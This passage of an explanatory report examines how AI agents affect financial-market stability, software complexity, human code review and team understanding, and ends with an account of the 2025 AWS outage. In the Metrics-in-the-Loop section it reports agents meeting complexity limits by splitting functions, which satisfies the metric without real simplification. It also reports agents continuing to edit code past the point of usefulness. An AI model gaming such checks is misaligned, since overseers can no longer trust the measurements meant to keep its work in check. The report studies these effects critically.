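Millions of people may soon each have an AI agent to manage their savings, but most of these agents would run on a few companies' models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that how agents are spread across the market and connected to one another matters more than how intelligent each one is. Varied agents could make prices more accurate by bringing in different information, but similar agents might all sell at once.

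The effect of similarity is easy to calculate. Suppose each agent's errors have a variance of σ² and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives the variance of the average error across N agents as

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't depend on N. If the errors are independent, the average of a million agents is almost perfectly accurate. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of a single agent, so a million agents are no better than two independent ones.

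*Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows that agents can each pass an individual test and still make the whole market fragile if they respond to the same events. If 100 agents each buy or sell one unit too many, independently and at random, most of the mistakes cancel and the total error is typically about 10 units. If they all make the same mistake, the total error is 100 units. Nobody can see this difference by examining one agent, which is a problem for any regulator who approves agents one at a time.

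The most detailed attempt to estimate the danger is *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), an independent researcher's simulation of AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings in a market of 20 shares. The shares' underlying returns come from real American share prices between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks. Each agent's view combines an opinion shared by all the AI models, one specific to its company's model, and one that reflects the individual client. Large sales push prices down, though less than in proportion to their size.

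The agents also follow automatic safety rules. For example, a client who normally keeps 60 percent of their money in shares has a volatility target of 12 percent a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility doubles to 24 percent, the agent halves the client's exposure to shares. When many agents do this together, prices fall and volatility rises further, so the agents sell again. Other agents halve a client's exposure once the portfolio has lost more than 15 percent. Clients also consult their agents more often after big market moves, as real investors tend to do.

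Kohli estimates that the agents' views are about as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents serve. This estimate assumes one company has about 80 percent of the market, which was its share of chatbot use in September 2026. Even if the clients were spread evenly over a very large number of companies, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5, because the models are so similar.

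In the simulation, the safety rules are a bigger danger than this similarity, because they all make agents sell at the same moment, which causes market-wide selling. Different views mostly lead agents to move money from one share to another, which can crowd them into the same companies without making the whole market fall.

| Change in the simulation | Effect on the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
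| AI agents replace an automated adviser that reviews each client about once a month | 1.47 to 1.9 times as large |
| The agents' share of the market doubles | About 40% larger |
| Clients spread across more AI companies | Almost none (+0.2%) |
| Agents use varied limits and trade in stages, with a breaker on their combined trading | 63% smaller |

The monthly adviser in the first row has the same views as the agents but does less damage because it reacts slowly and reviews different clients on different days. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, prices fell about 8.6 percentage points more than they actually did.

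The finding that more AI companies would not help should be treated cautiously, because Kohli's assumptions make it likely. The agents' views can move a portfolio only slightly from its normal mix, and the same safety rules apply whichever company supplied the model. The choice of model might matter a great deal if a language model could sell everything on its own after reading alarming news. In Kohli's own figures, tampering with a leading company's model would also do almost six times as much damage as tampering with a model in a market divided among many suppliers.

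The result about safety rules seems more solid, since something similar has already happened. In October 1987, institutions managing tens of billions of dollars used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which sold automatically as prices fell, and their selling deepened that month's crash. The 2010 program that ignored prices and the 2015 pauses also followed simple rules, and they caused problems without AI.

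In the simulation, varying the limits and staggering sales has no measurable cost to clients. In a real crash, though, whoever sells first gets the best price, so a company that makes its agents wait may lose customers to one that doesn't. The firms that spent fortunes to trade a few milliseconds faster faced the same incentive. Companies are therefore unlikely to slow their agents down voluntarily, and a regulator would probably have to impose the delay on all of them at once.

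## Whether AI agents make software more complex, 2024 to 2026

Software offers the most direct test of the second step of the claim, that people build more complex systems when complexity becomes easier to manage. Outsiders can rarely see inside a power company or a trading firm, but anyone can read the code of millions of software projects on the website GitHub. Programmers' systems record the date and author of every change, so researchers can take a project as it stood in any past month and measure its complexity with a program. They can also compare the thousands of projects that started using AI agents, at different times, with similar projects that did not.

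### Scoring ten lines by hand

The function below adds up delivery charges for a list of orders. It skips unpaid orders, charges 15 for anything heavier than 20 kilograms, and charges 5 for the rest.

```
1   def delivery(orders):
2       total = 0
3       for order in orders:
4           if order.paid:
5               if order.weight > 20:
6                   total += 15
7               else:
8                   total += 5
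9       print(total)
10      return total
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. In simple cases, it equals the number of points where the code branches, plus one. Cognitive complexity, a measure from 2018, is meant to reflect how hard the code is for a person to follow, so a branch nested inside another adds more to the score than one that isn't nested.

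| Line | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (`for`) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (`if`, one level deep) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 (`if`, two levels deep) | 1 | 3 |
| 7 (`else`) | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** |

Suppose a programmer moves lines 5 to 8 into a separate function. The program does what it did before, but the total cyclomatic score rises from 4 to 5 and the total cognitive score falls from 7 to 5. The most complex function now has a cyclomatic score of 3. A study's result can therefore depend on which measure the researchers use, and on whether they add up scores across the whole project or look at each function separately.

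### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. They matched these projects with 1,380 that never adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had developed similarly over the previous six months.

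The researchers compared the groups using a method called difference-in-differences. Because most projects grow anyway, the method subtracts the matched projects' increase in complexity from the adopters' increase. Suppose the adopters' average complexity rises from 1,000 points before adoption to 1,500 afterwards, while the matched projects' average rises from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 500 − 200, or 300 points. This assumes that both groups would have grown alike without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption.

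| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +2.6%, not statistically significant |
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not statistically significant |

The average increase in lines added reflects a short burst. Projects added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. The increases in complexity and static-analysis warnings lasted. These warnings come from a program that inspects code without running it. Most of the new ones concerned style and maintenance, such as poor names and leftover code, though security warnings also rose a little. The increases were larger in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, as one would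 expect if Cursor caused them.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods. One gave a 26 percent rise in complexity, and the other gave a statistically insignificant fall of 4 percent. The second method estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, and many of those groups were small, so it could easily have missed a real increase. Even so, the researchers rightly advise caution about their results on code quality.

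He and colleagues also tested whether the extra complexity slowed the projects down. Their panel model follows each project from month to month and estimates whether higher complexity leads to less new code the next month, holding project size and other factors constant. Because a burst of work can itself raise complexity, the model uses complexity from earlier months to separate cause from effect. They report that doubling complexity cuts the lines added later by 64.5 percent. Their published coefficient, −0.718 on logarithmic scales, seems to imply a smaller but still serious cut of about 39 percent, since 2 to the power of −0.718 is about 0.61.

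But complexity rose by only 41.6 percent. With the same coefficient, that would reduce later output by about 22 percent, far too little to cancel a burst of three to five times normal output. He and colleagues agree that complexity probably can't explain the whole slowdown. They suspect many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to more independent agents, which write a whole change and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Most of the projects studied adopted agents between April and June 2025. Complexity rose by about 35 percent. It rose just as much in projects whose programmers already used AI editors, even though those projects added only 1 percent more lines than expected. But complexity in those projects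 had already started to rise above the expected level two months before they adopted agents, so the result doesn't clearly show that agents' code is more tangled as well as more plentiful.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), however, links AI adoption in open-source projects to short-term changes in activity, but not to worse code or lasting productivity gains.

### Why a later estimate is so much lower

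*Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, July 2026), a larger study, found an effect on complexity about a quarter the size of the earlier estimate. It identified 1,888 projects that had adopted agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. Its main analysis used the 603 with a genuine record from before adoption. Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11 percent in Python projects, and cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3 to 4 percent across all languages.

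Most of the gap probably comes from how complexity is measured. He's figure is the total complexity of the whole codebase, so it rises when a project gains functions, even very simple ones. If each function becomes 11 percent more complex and the project has 28 percent more functions than it otherwise would, the total rises by 42 percent (1.11 × 1.28 = 1.42). Growth on that scale is plausible for a young project. One that had grown steadily for 17 months, about the median age in He's sample, and then grew at four times its usual pace for a month would end up about 17 percent larger than if it had kept its usual pace.

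The panel model in He's study supports the same conclusion. Projects that adopted Cursor had only about 9 percent more complexity than projects of similar size and pace that did not, which is close to Xu's 11 percent. The match is imperfect evidence because the 41.6 percent estimate also adjusted for lines of code, and because the panel model accounts for the previous month's complexity, so its 9 percent could build up over time.

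Newer tools seem to explain much less of the gap between He's estimate and Xu's. Agarwal and colleagues used the same whole-codebase measure on agents adopted mostly in spring 2025 and still got 35 percent. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about a fifth of the way from He's estimate to Xu's, and the difference from He's is within the margin of error.

The effect of the sample is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues left out projects with little history before adoption, where a month of heavy work produces the largest percentage increase. Their 11 percent figure also covers only Python, while almost half the projects studied by He and colleagues were mainly in TypeScript. Language probably doesn't matter much, because He and colleagues found broadly similar results across the main languages, but nobody has run both measures on both sets of projects.

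Both estimates can therefore be right. Someone reviewing a single function has slightly harder code to read, while someone responsible for the whole system has much more code to oversee. The total amount of code is closer to what the coverage model calls load. The larger estimate is also the relevant one for rebound, because it includes the code that people chose to add once adding it became easier. Some of that code is presumably useful, but neither measure distinguishes a widely wanted feature from an unnecessary layer of abstraction.

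Many open-source maintainers feared that fewer newcomers would join if agents took the easy tasks and made the code harder to read. Xu and colleagues also tested this, and found that the number of newcomers did not fall significantly, even in the groups of projects where complexity rose. New contributors were also as likely to stay as before. This suggests that the added complexity did not keep people out, but it is weaker evidence that they still understood the code, since newcomers can use agents too.

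### Repeated code that the usual measures miss

Two functions that do the same job can each be simple, but someone may later fix a bug in one without knowing about the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a popular Python project. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, then compared every new function with all the functions already in the project. Each pull request got the similarity score of its closest match.

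Agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people's. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, cyclomatic complexity barely differed between agents' and people's. He and colleagues had found no clear increase in duplicated lines either, but their tool looks for long stretches of nearly identical code, so it would usually miss an existing function that an agent had rewritten differently.

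The result comes from one project. The score also uses only the closest match, so a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances to score high than one that adds a single function. Some of the difference could arise because agents add more functions at a time. The project would still be growing, but that would be less worrying than agents overlooking existing code.

### Whether agents can clean up after themselves

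However, agents might be able to simplify code as easily as they write it, by refactoring it (reorganising it without changing what it does). If they did enough of this, complexity could stay level while output grew.

Agents have had modest results when refactoring real projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,907 commits in which agents set out to refactor Java code. The most effective group of changes typically made a class (a unit of related functions) about 15 lines shorter and slightly less complex. But the median change in "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design, was zero. Code that an agent moves out of one class usually ends up in another, as in the delivery example, so the project as a whole may be no simpler. Removing repetition was the motive for 1.1 percent of agents' refactoring, compared with 13.7 percent of people's.

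Code sometimes becomes more complex when AI agents try to make it easier to read. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 commits in which agents said they were making Python code more readable. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7 percent of the commits and fell in only 9.7 percent. Some of them may also have added features, which would raise complexity for a good reason.

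More recent agents do better on the first attempt, but they keep changing the code when they should stop. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to refactor each of 60 small Java programs ten times in a row. Cognitive complexity dropped sharply after the first request and hardly changed after that, while the agents went on adding code and connections between classes. They left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, but scheduling an automatic clean-up every night would amount to much the same request.

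A harder test is whether agents can keep code simple while they extend it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then add to it in several stages, without knowing what would come next. The share of a program's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic score above 10 rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 human-maintained projects. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The comparison with people is rough, because each stage adds a whole feature, while a human commit may only correct a typo. When told to avoid bloated code, the agents started with better code, but it mostly deteriorated just as quickly.

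Newer models were not always better. The average share fell from 73 percent with GPT 5.2 Codex to 49 percent with GPT 5.5, but rose slightly, from 70 to 76 percent, across three successive versions of Claude Opus.

Regular measurement made a much bigger difference. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four later models on 35 of the same problems. After each change, the agent received an automatic report listing any function it had just edited that scored above 6, with an instruction to bring it under the limit. A comparison group got general reminders about quality but no measurements.

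| Model | Complexity in functions above 10, reminders only | With complexity reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | Under 1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53% | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | Under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5% | Under 1% |

The reports had no clear effect on whether the programs worked, though in one analysis programs seemed to work slightly less often when agents also got reports on their tests. The near-zero figures overstate the improvement, because an agent can meet the limit by cutting a long function into pieces, as the programmer did with the delivery function. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back together, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained for the first three models in the table. Total branching still fell by 14 to 21 percent for those models, so some of the simplification was real.

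There is a hint of the same thing in real projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the projects from the Agarwal study by whether they contained written instructions or other settings for AI tools. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53 percent without such files and by 27 percent with them. Teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully or use better models, so the files themselves may explain little of the difference. Even so, how much complexity agents add seems to depend a good deal on how people manage them. A project can set a limit on complexity and enforce it automatically, provided someone decides that the limit is worth the trouble.

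### Open-source projects and older tools

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-source projects, many of them small. The median project in He's study had three contributors. Volunteers can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, and few projects have staff whose job is to test other people's code. A company might catch more bad code before accepting it, but it might also keep using an agent and adding code long after a volunteer would have stopped.

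The tools have changed even more than the projects. Most adopters in He's study started before or shortly after Cursor made its agent the default in February 2025, and Agarwal's data end in November 2025. Chapados and colleagues tested models from the second half of 2026, but on exercises far smaller than the systems companies depend on. Better models might write simpler code, but they might also let teams produce much more of it, and only measurements of whole projects can show which effect is larger.

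Those measurements are getting harder to make, because difference-in-differences needs projects that have not adopted the tool for comparison. Of the 806 projects in He's study that adopted Cursor, 382 may already have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming by hand. By June 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) described coding agents as ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, with a large proportion built almost entirely by agents. Such projects have no period before AI to serve as a baseline, and similar new projects written by people alone are becoming hard to find.

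## Whether people can keep up with AI-written code, 2025 to 2026

As agents add more code, people have more to check, usually through code review. A programmer submits a pull request, a colleague reads the changes and comments on them, and the programmer revises them until the colleague approves. Reviews are meant to catch defects, but Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, also list passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code as purposes. A good review therefore improves the change and gives a second person an understanding of it. AI might be able to improve the change, but a colleague still has to read the code to understand it.

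### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from the company between January 2024 and April 2026. Several of the researchers also worked on the Cursor study.

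The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. AI may not explain the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate, which accounts for changes that affected everyone at the company, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

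The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The figures below apply these shares to the growing total, scaled so that the company starts with 100 pull requests.

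| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 | 2.4× |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Not reviewed by anyone | 11 | 99 | 9× |

In the coverage model, *b* is 3.1. If any human review counts as a check, *a* is 2.4, and coverage falls to about three-quarters of its earlier level. If only a review with a comment counts, *a* is 1.7, and coverage falls to about half. Neither measure is very good, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, or skim it and comment on a typo. But by both measures, people at this company did more checking in total and still covered a smaller share of the changes.

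The extra checking was also fairly shallow. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, but approved roughly twice as many without comment after it. Careful review remained slow. The slowest tenth of pull requests that got a commented review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and more than about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review.

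Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, looking at about 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end. Gan's formula, which adds the share of checking that machines can do reliably, gives a rough idea of how good they would need to be. If people comment on 21 percent of the changes that machines can't check, machines would have to match a commenting colleague on about 23 percent of all changes to bring coverage back to 39 percent (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.21 ≈ 0.39). That seems achievable for a good AI reviewer, but nobody measured how well the company's automated reviewers did.

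There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for developers' workload. Bug fixes did grow faster than other work (2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests), but it's impossible to tell from the data whether the bugs were old or new. He and colleagues did not measure defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. The company's experience is therefore good evidence that human checking can fall behind, but it is unclear whether serious errors got through as a result.

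### What reviewers say

Newman and her co-authors, three of whom work at Microsoft, studied a much larger software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they did a lot of reviewing, and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Only 9 percent of the people they contacted gave usable answers, so developers with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

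The researchers asked smaller groups how review had changed. Of 322 developers, 71 percent agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now caught many small errors, which left them free to think about bigger ones. But the shift was also partly forced on them. More than half of the 322 said they spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem.

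Only some of reviewers' problems got worse. The table shows the share of developers who ran into each problem more often than before AI-assisted coding, and the share who ran into it less often.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
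| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The author's revisions did not deal with the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is less reassuring when read alongside the second. AI is good at writing descriptions, so a reviewer may now get a clear description of a change from an author who doesn't understand it. One interviewee said he used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but now had to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it.

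AI review did not seem to solve the problem of volume. About 82 percent of respondents had tried it, and most of them used it at least half the time. Newman and colleagues compared four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review with how hard they found it to keep up. None was associated with less difficulty, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more. Developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try these tools, so this result doesn't show that the tools are useless. Of the respondents who answered questions about AI review, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. AI may have helped each reviewer, but not enough to keep up with the growing number of changes.

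The survey is least clear about whether review still helps people understand the codebase, which is the purpose of review that AI can't take over. 43 percent of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining that understanding and 38 percent disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. There may have been no change on average, or some teams may have lost a good deal while others gained. The result for mentoring was clearer, with 62 percent agreeing that reviews felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author and 19 percent disagreeing. One interviewee said he was merely passing comments through to somebody's AI.

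### Understanding code that AI wrote

People can misjudge how well they understand code, so it helps to test them. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks. Each participant solved one by hand and one with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Once the first two programs had passed tests, the researchers planted four errors in each, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They then asked the participants to find as many of the errors as they could.

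| | Wrote the code | Generated it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found 11 percent more errors in code they had written than in code they had generated, and took 20 percent less time. They missed 20 percent of the errors in the generated code and 11.5 percent in their own. They still understood the generated code better than code they had never seen, so prompting an AI and fixing its mistakes does teach people something. Those who copied more of the AI's code, or pasted in more of the task description instead of writing their own prompts, tended to take longer to find each error.

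For a task this small, using AI was probably worthwhile. It saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute each time the participant came back to the code, so they could come back about twenty times before losing the time they had saved. That calculation leaves out the extra missed errors, which could matter far more than the time.

Each task needed only a single method, a short named piece of code, and participants returned to it within the same session. Part of the advantage of writing by hand was that participants remembered their code, and that memory would fade over months. The study also used a modest model, a version of Qwen3-32B that ran on the researchers' own computers with reasoning turned off. A stronger model might leave people with less to do and so less to learn, but it might also write code closer to what they expect. All the participants agreed that they generally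 understand generated code less well than their own, and several expected the gap to grow with the size of the task.

In 2026 Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn a new tool as well when AI helps them. They had 52 developers use an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Oertel and colleagues, those with AI assistance did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. This supports Gan's worry about where future evaluators will come from, since someone who doesn't know how a library works will find it hard to judge an agent's use of it.

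Most of these experiments used chatbots, whereas by late 2026 many programmers hand whole tasks to agents. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot, and those with the agent knew substantially less about their own code. However, Borg and colleagues found that developers who later extended other people's software did no worse when it had been written with AI than when it had been written without it. The problem may therefore be more that nobody learns the code by writing it than that AI writes unusually confusing code.

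### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping unfinished code to taking out a loan, because it saves time now but makes every later change take more work. This became known as technical debt. In 2026 the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey extended the comparison to cognitive debt, which she describes as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. A team can therefore have a great deal of cognitive debt even when its program is tidy and has little technical debt. Storey also describes intent debt, which builds up when nobody records what the software is for and why the team made its choices.

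*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich, Storey and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt more precisely as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, it does no harm if a programmer knows nothing about half of the system, provided a colleague knows that half. The harm comes from the part nobody understands, which can grow surprisingly fast. If five people maintain 100 modules, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of understanding any given module, nobody will understand about 3 of the modules. If each person's chance falls to 20 percent, that number rises to about 33.

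Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly blog posts and company articles by people who build software. A common complaint was that lost understanding stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass, and appears only when somebody has to change the system or repair it in a hurry. One writer claimed that a fix that takes ten minutes when somebody understands the system takes four hours when nobody does. Others objected that programmers have always copied code they didn't understand and that AI only makes an old bad habit worse. Because the researchers searched for writing about lost understanding, their review can show what the problem looks like but not how common it is.

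People who build coding agents describe much the same thing. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 of them, mostly at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another said he knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt he had to keep moving.

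Some teams now have the agent debug the code. When a bug appears, one interviewee explained, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The agent finds and fixes the cause, and the team runs regression tests to check that existing features still work. Of those surveyed, 54 percent rated this as effective, the lowest figure for any practice in the study. Another interviewee would treat the code as disposable, keeping the specifications and tests and having AI rewrite the program for each new version. About two-thirds of respondents thought that would work.

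A team that hands the diagnosis back to the agent keeps some oversight. It has mostly lost its understanding of the code, but it can check some of the results with tests and can usually restore an earlier version if a fix goes wrong. Oversight is weakest when the tests don't cover a failure and the agent can't solve it. The team then has to take over in unusual conditions and without practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and its members may never have known the system.

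Most of the proposed remedies try to make people stop and learn. Some developers refuse to merge any code they can't explain, and one set up an agent that quizzes people about a change before letting them save it. Others rotate responsibility for parts of the system or write down the reasons for each decision. There is little evidence yet on which of these work. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a live map of a project that shows what an agent is changing. Eight developers with the map had a better grasp of how the parts fit together than eight with only a chat window, but the two groups scored about the same on overall understanding. The developers with the map also found the work more mentally demanding, though they reported putting in less effort. The extra mental demand may be unavoidable if the aim is to get people to think.

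### Whether a person must review every change

Software organisations have reacted in opposite ways. According to Newman and colleagues, a person must review every pull request under guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of the Linux operating system. StrongDM, a security company, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". OpenAI has also experimented with having agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

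OWASP and Debian give security and human responsibility as their reasons. AI-written code can contain flaws that its tests don't reveal, and a project needs somebody to answer for what it publishes. Reviewing the changes also helps keep cognitive debt down if people really read them, but a rule can't make them pay attention. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, and those approvals would all have satisfied a rule requiring human review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who want people to stay involved, warn that overseeing agents can itself weaken the overseer, and recommend tools that force reviewers to think for themselves.

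The argument for agent-run development begins with speed. If a person has to read every change, a team can't produce software faster than its members can read, however good the agents become. A tired reviewer who approves everything delays the work and adds very little safety. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed compared AI to compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers once wanted to inspect those instructions, but almost nobody does now.

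Programmers could safely stop reading a compiler's output because they had good reason to think it was right. An agent is much harder to trust because it has to guess what a vague request means, while a compiler follows fixed rules. Of the 20 agent builders, 18 said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good, and existing tests may be outdated or miss problems such as poor security. Tidy code also still matters when agents review it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers cost more to run on lower-quality code.

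Hardly any outcome data exist for choosing between the two policies. The closest evidence comes from the company where the share of human-reviewed pull requests fell to 68 percent while the rate of reverted changes stayed flat. This is some evidence against requiring human review of every change, but it only weakly supports dropping human review entirely, because people still reviewed most changes and may have chosen the riskier ones. A company could run a much better test by randomly assigning low-risk changes to human or AI review and counting the bugs and outages over the following year. It would also need to test whether its developers could still explain and repair the system, since a team can lose that ability long before anything breaks.

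Many teams already do something in between. In Newman's survey, 36 percent of those asked about attention said they decide how closely to read a change by assessing its risk. The most popular remedy was to expect authors to check their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review it. This gives more of the checking to the person whose change requires it and should mean that at least one human knows the code, although authors tend to overlook their own mistakes.

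One developer whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed would keep people firmly in charge of login systems, payments, database changes and anything that deletes data, even if AI writes much of the rest. This seems sensible, because restoring yesterday's code can undo a badly designed menu but can't bring back a customer's deleted records.

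## Cloud services, driverless cars and AI agents in operations, 2025 to 2026

Large internet companies leave much of the work of keeping their software running to automatic systems, which steer traffic away from broken machines and add machines when demand rises. Engineers deal with whatever the automation can't. This arrangement failed in different ways at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 and with driverless cars in San Francisco two months later. By 2026, companies were also giving some of the engineers' work to AI agents.

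### An empty address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to the DynamoDB database in AWS's northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. The failure stopped Amazon's Prime streaming and crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

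Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which works like a phone book for computers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the database's entry came to be empty. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently, so that the others can carry on if one breaks. That night, two of them got in each other's way:

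1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere, then began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had compared the plans only at the start, so it did not notice the mistake.
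4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address disappeared from the entry.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to intervene manually. They found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure.

Most of the disruption came later. The part of AWS that rents out computers keeps a "lease" on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to maintain it. Many leases had expired during the outage, and a management program now tried to renew them all. Suppose the program can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It would finish in three minutes if 3,000 servers were waiting, but with 50,000, most attempts would expire before the program reached them and would go back into the queue.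 AWS's program got stuck in roughly this way, and the company had no established procedure for fixing this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited new requests and restarted the program's machines, which cleared the queue.

By 5:28 a.m. customers could start new computers again, but some couldn't connect to anything because of a backlog of network settings. Automatic health checks then repeatedly removed working equipment from service and restored it, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. Customers had also been unable to open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but it received invalid account data and blocked their access.

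The conflict could not have happened with a single Enactor, so this is another case of a safety precaution adding a new way to fail, as Perrow warned. It is weaker evidence that people had lost control, because engineers diagnosed the original fault fairly quickly and AWS afterwards switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. The recovery is more worrying because nearly 12 of the 14½ hours came after engineers had repaired the address record. It took that long because services that normally kept one another running had to restart together, and neither this delay nor the original fault required AI.

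### When every car asks for help at once

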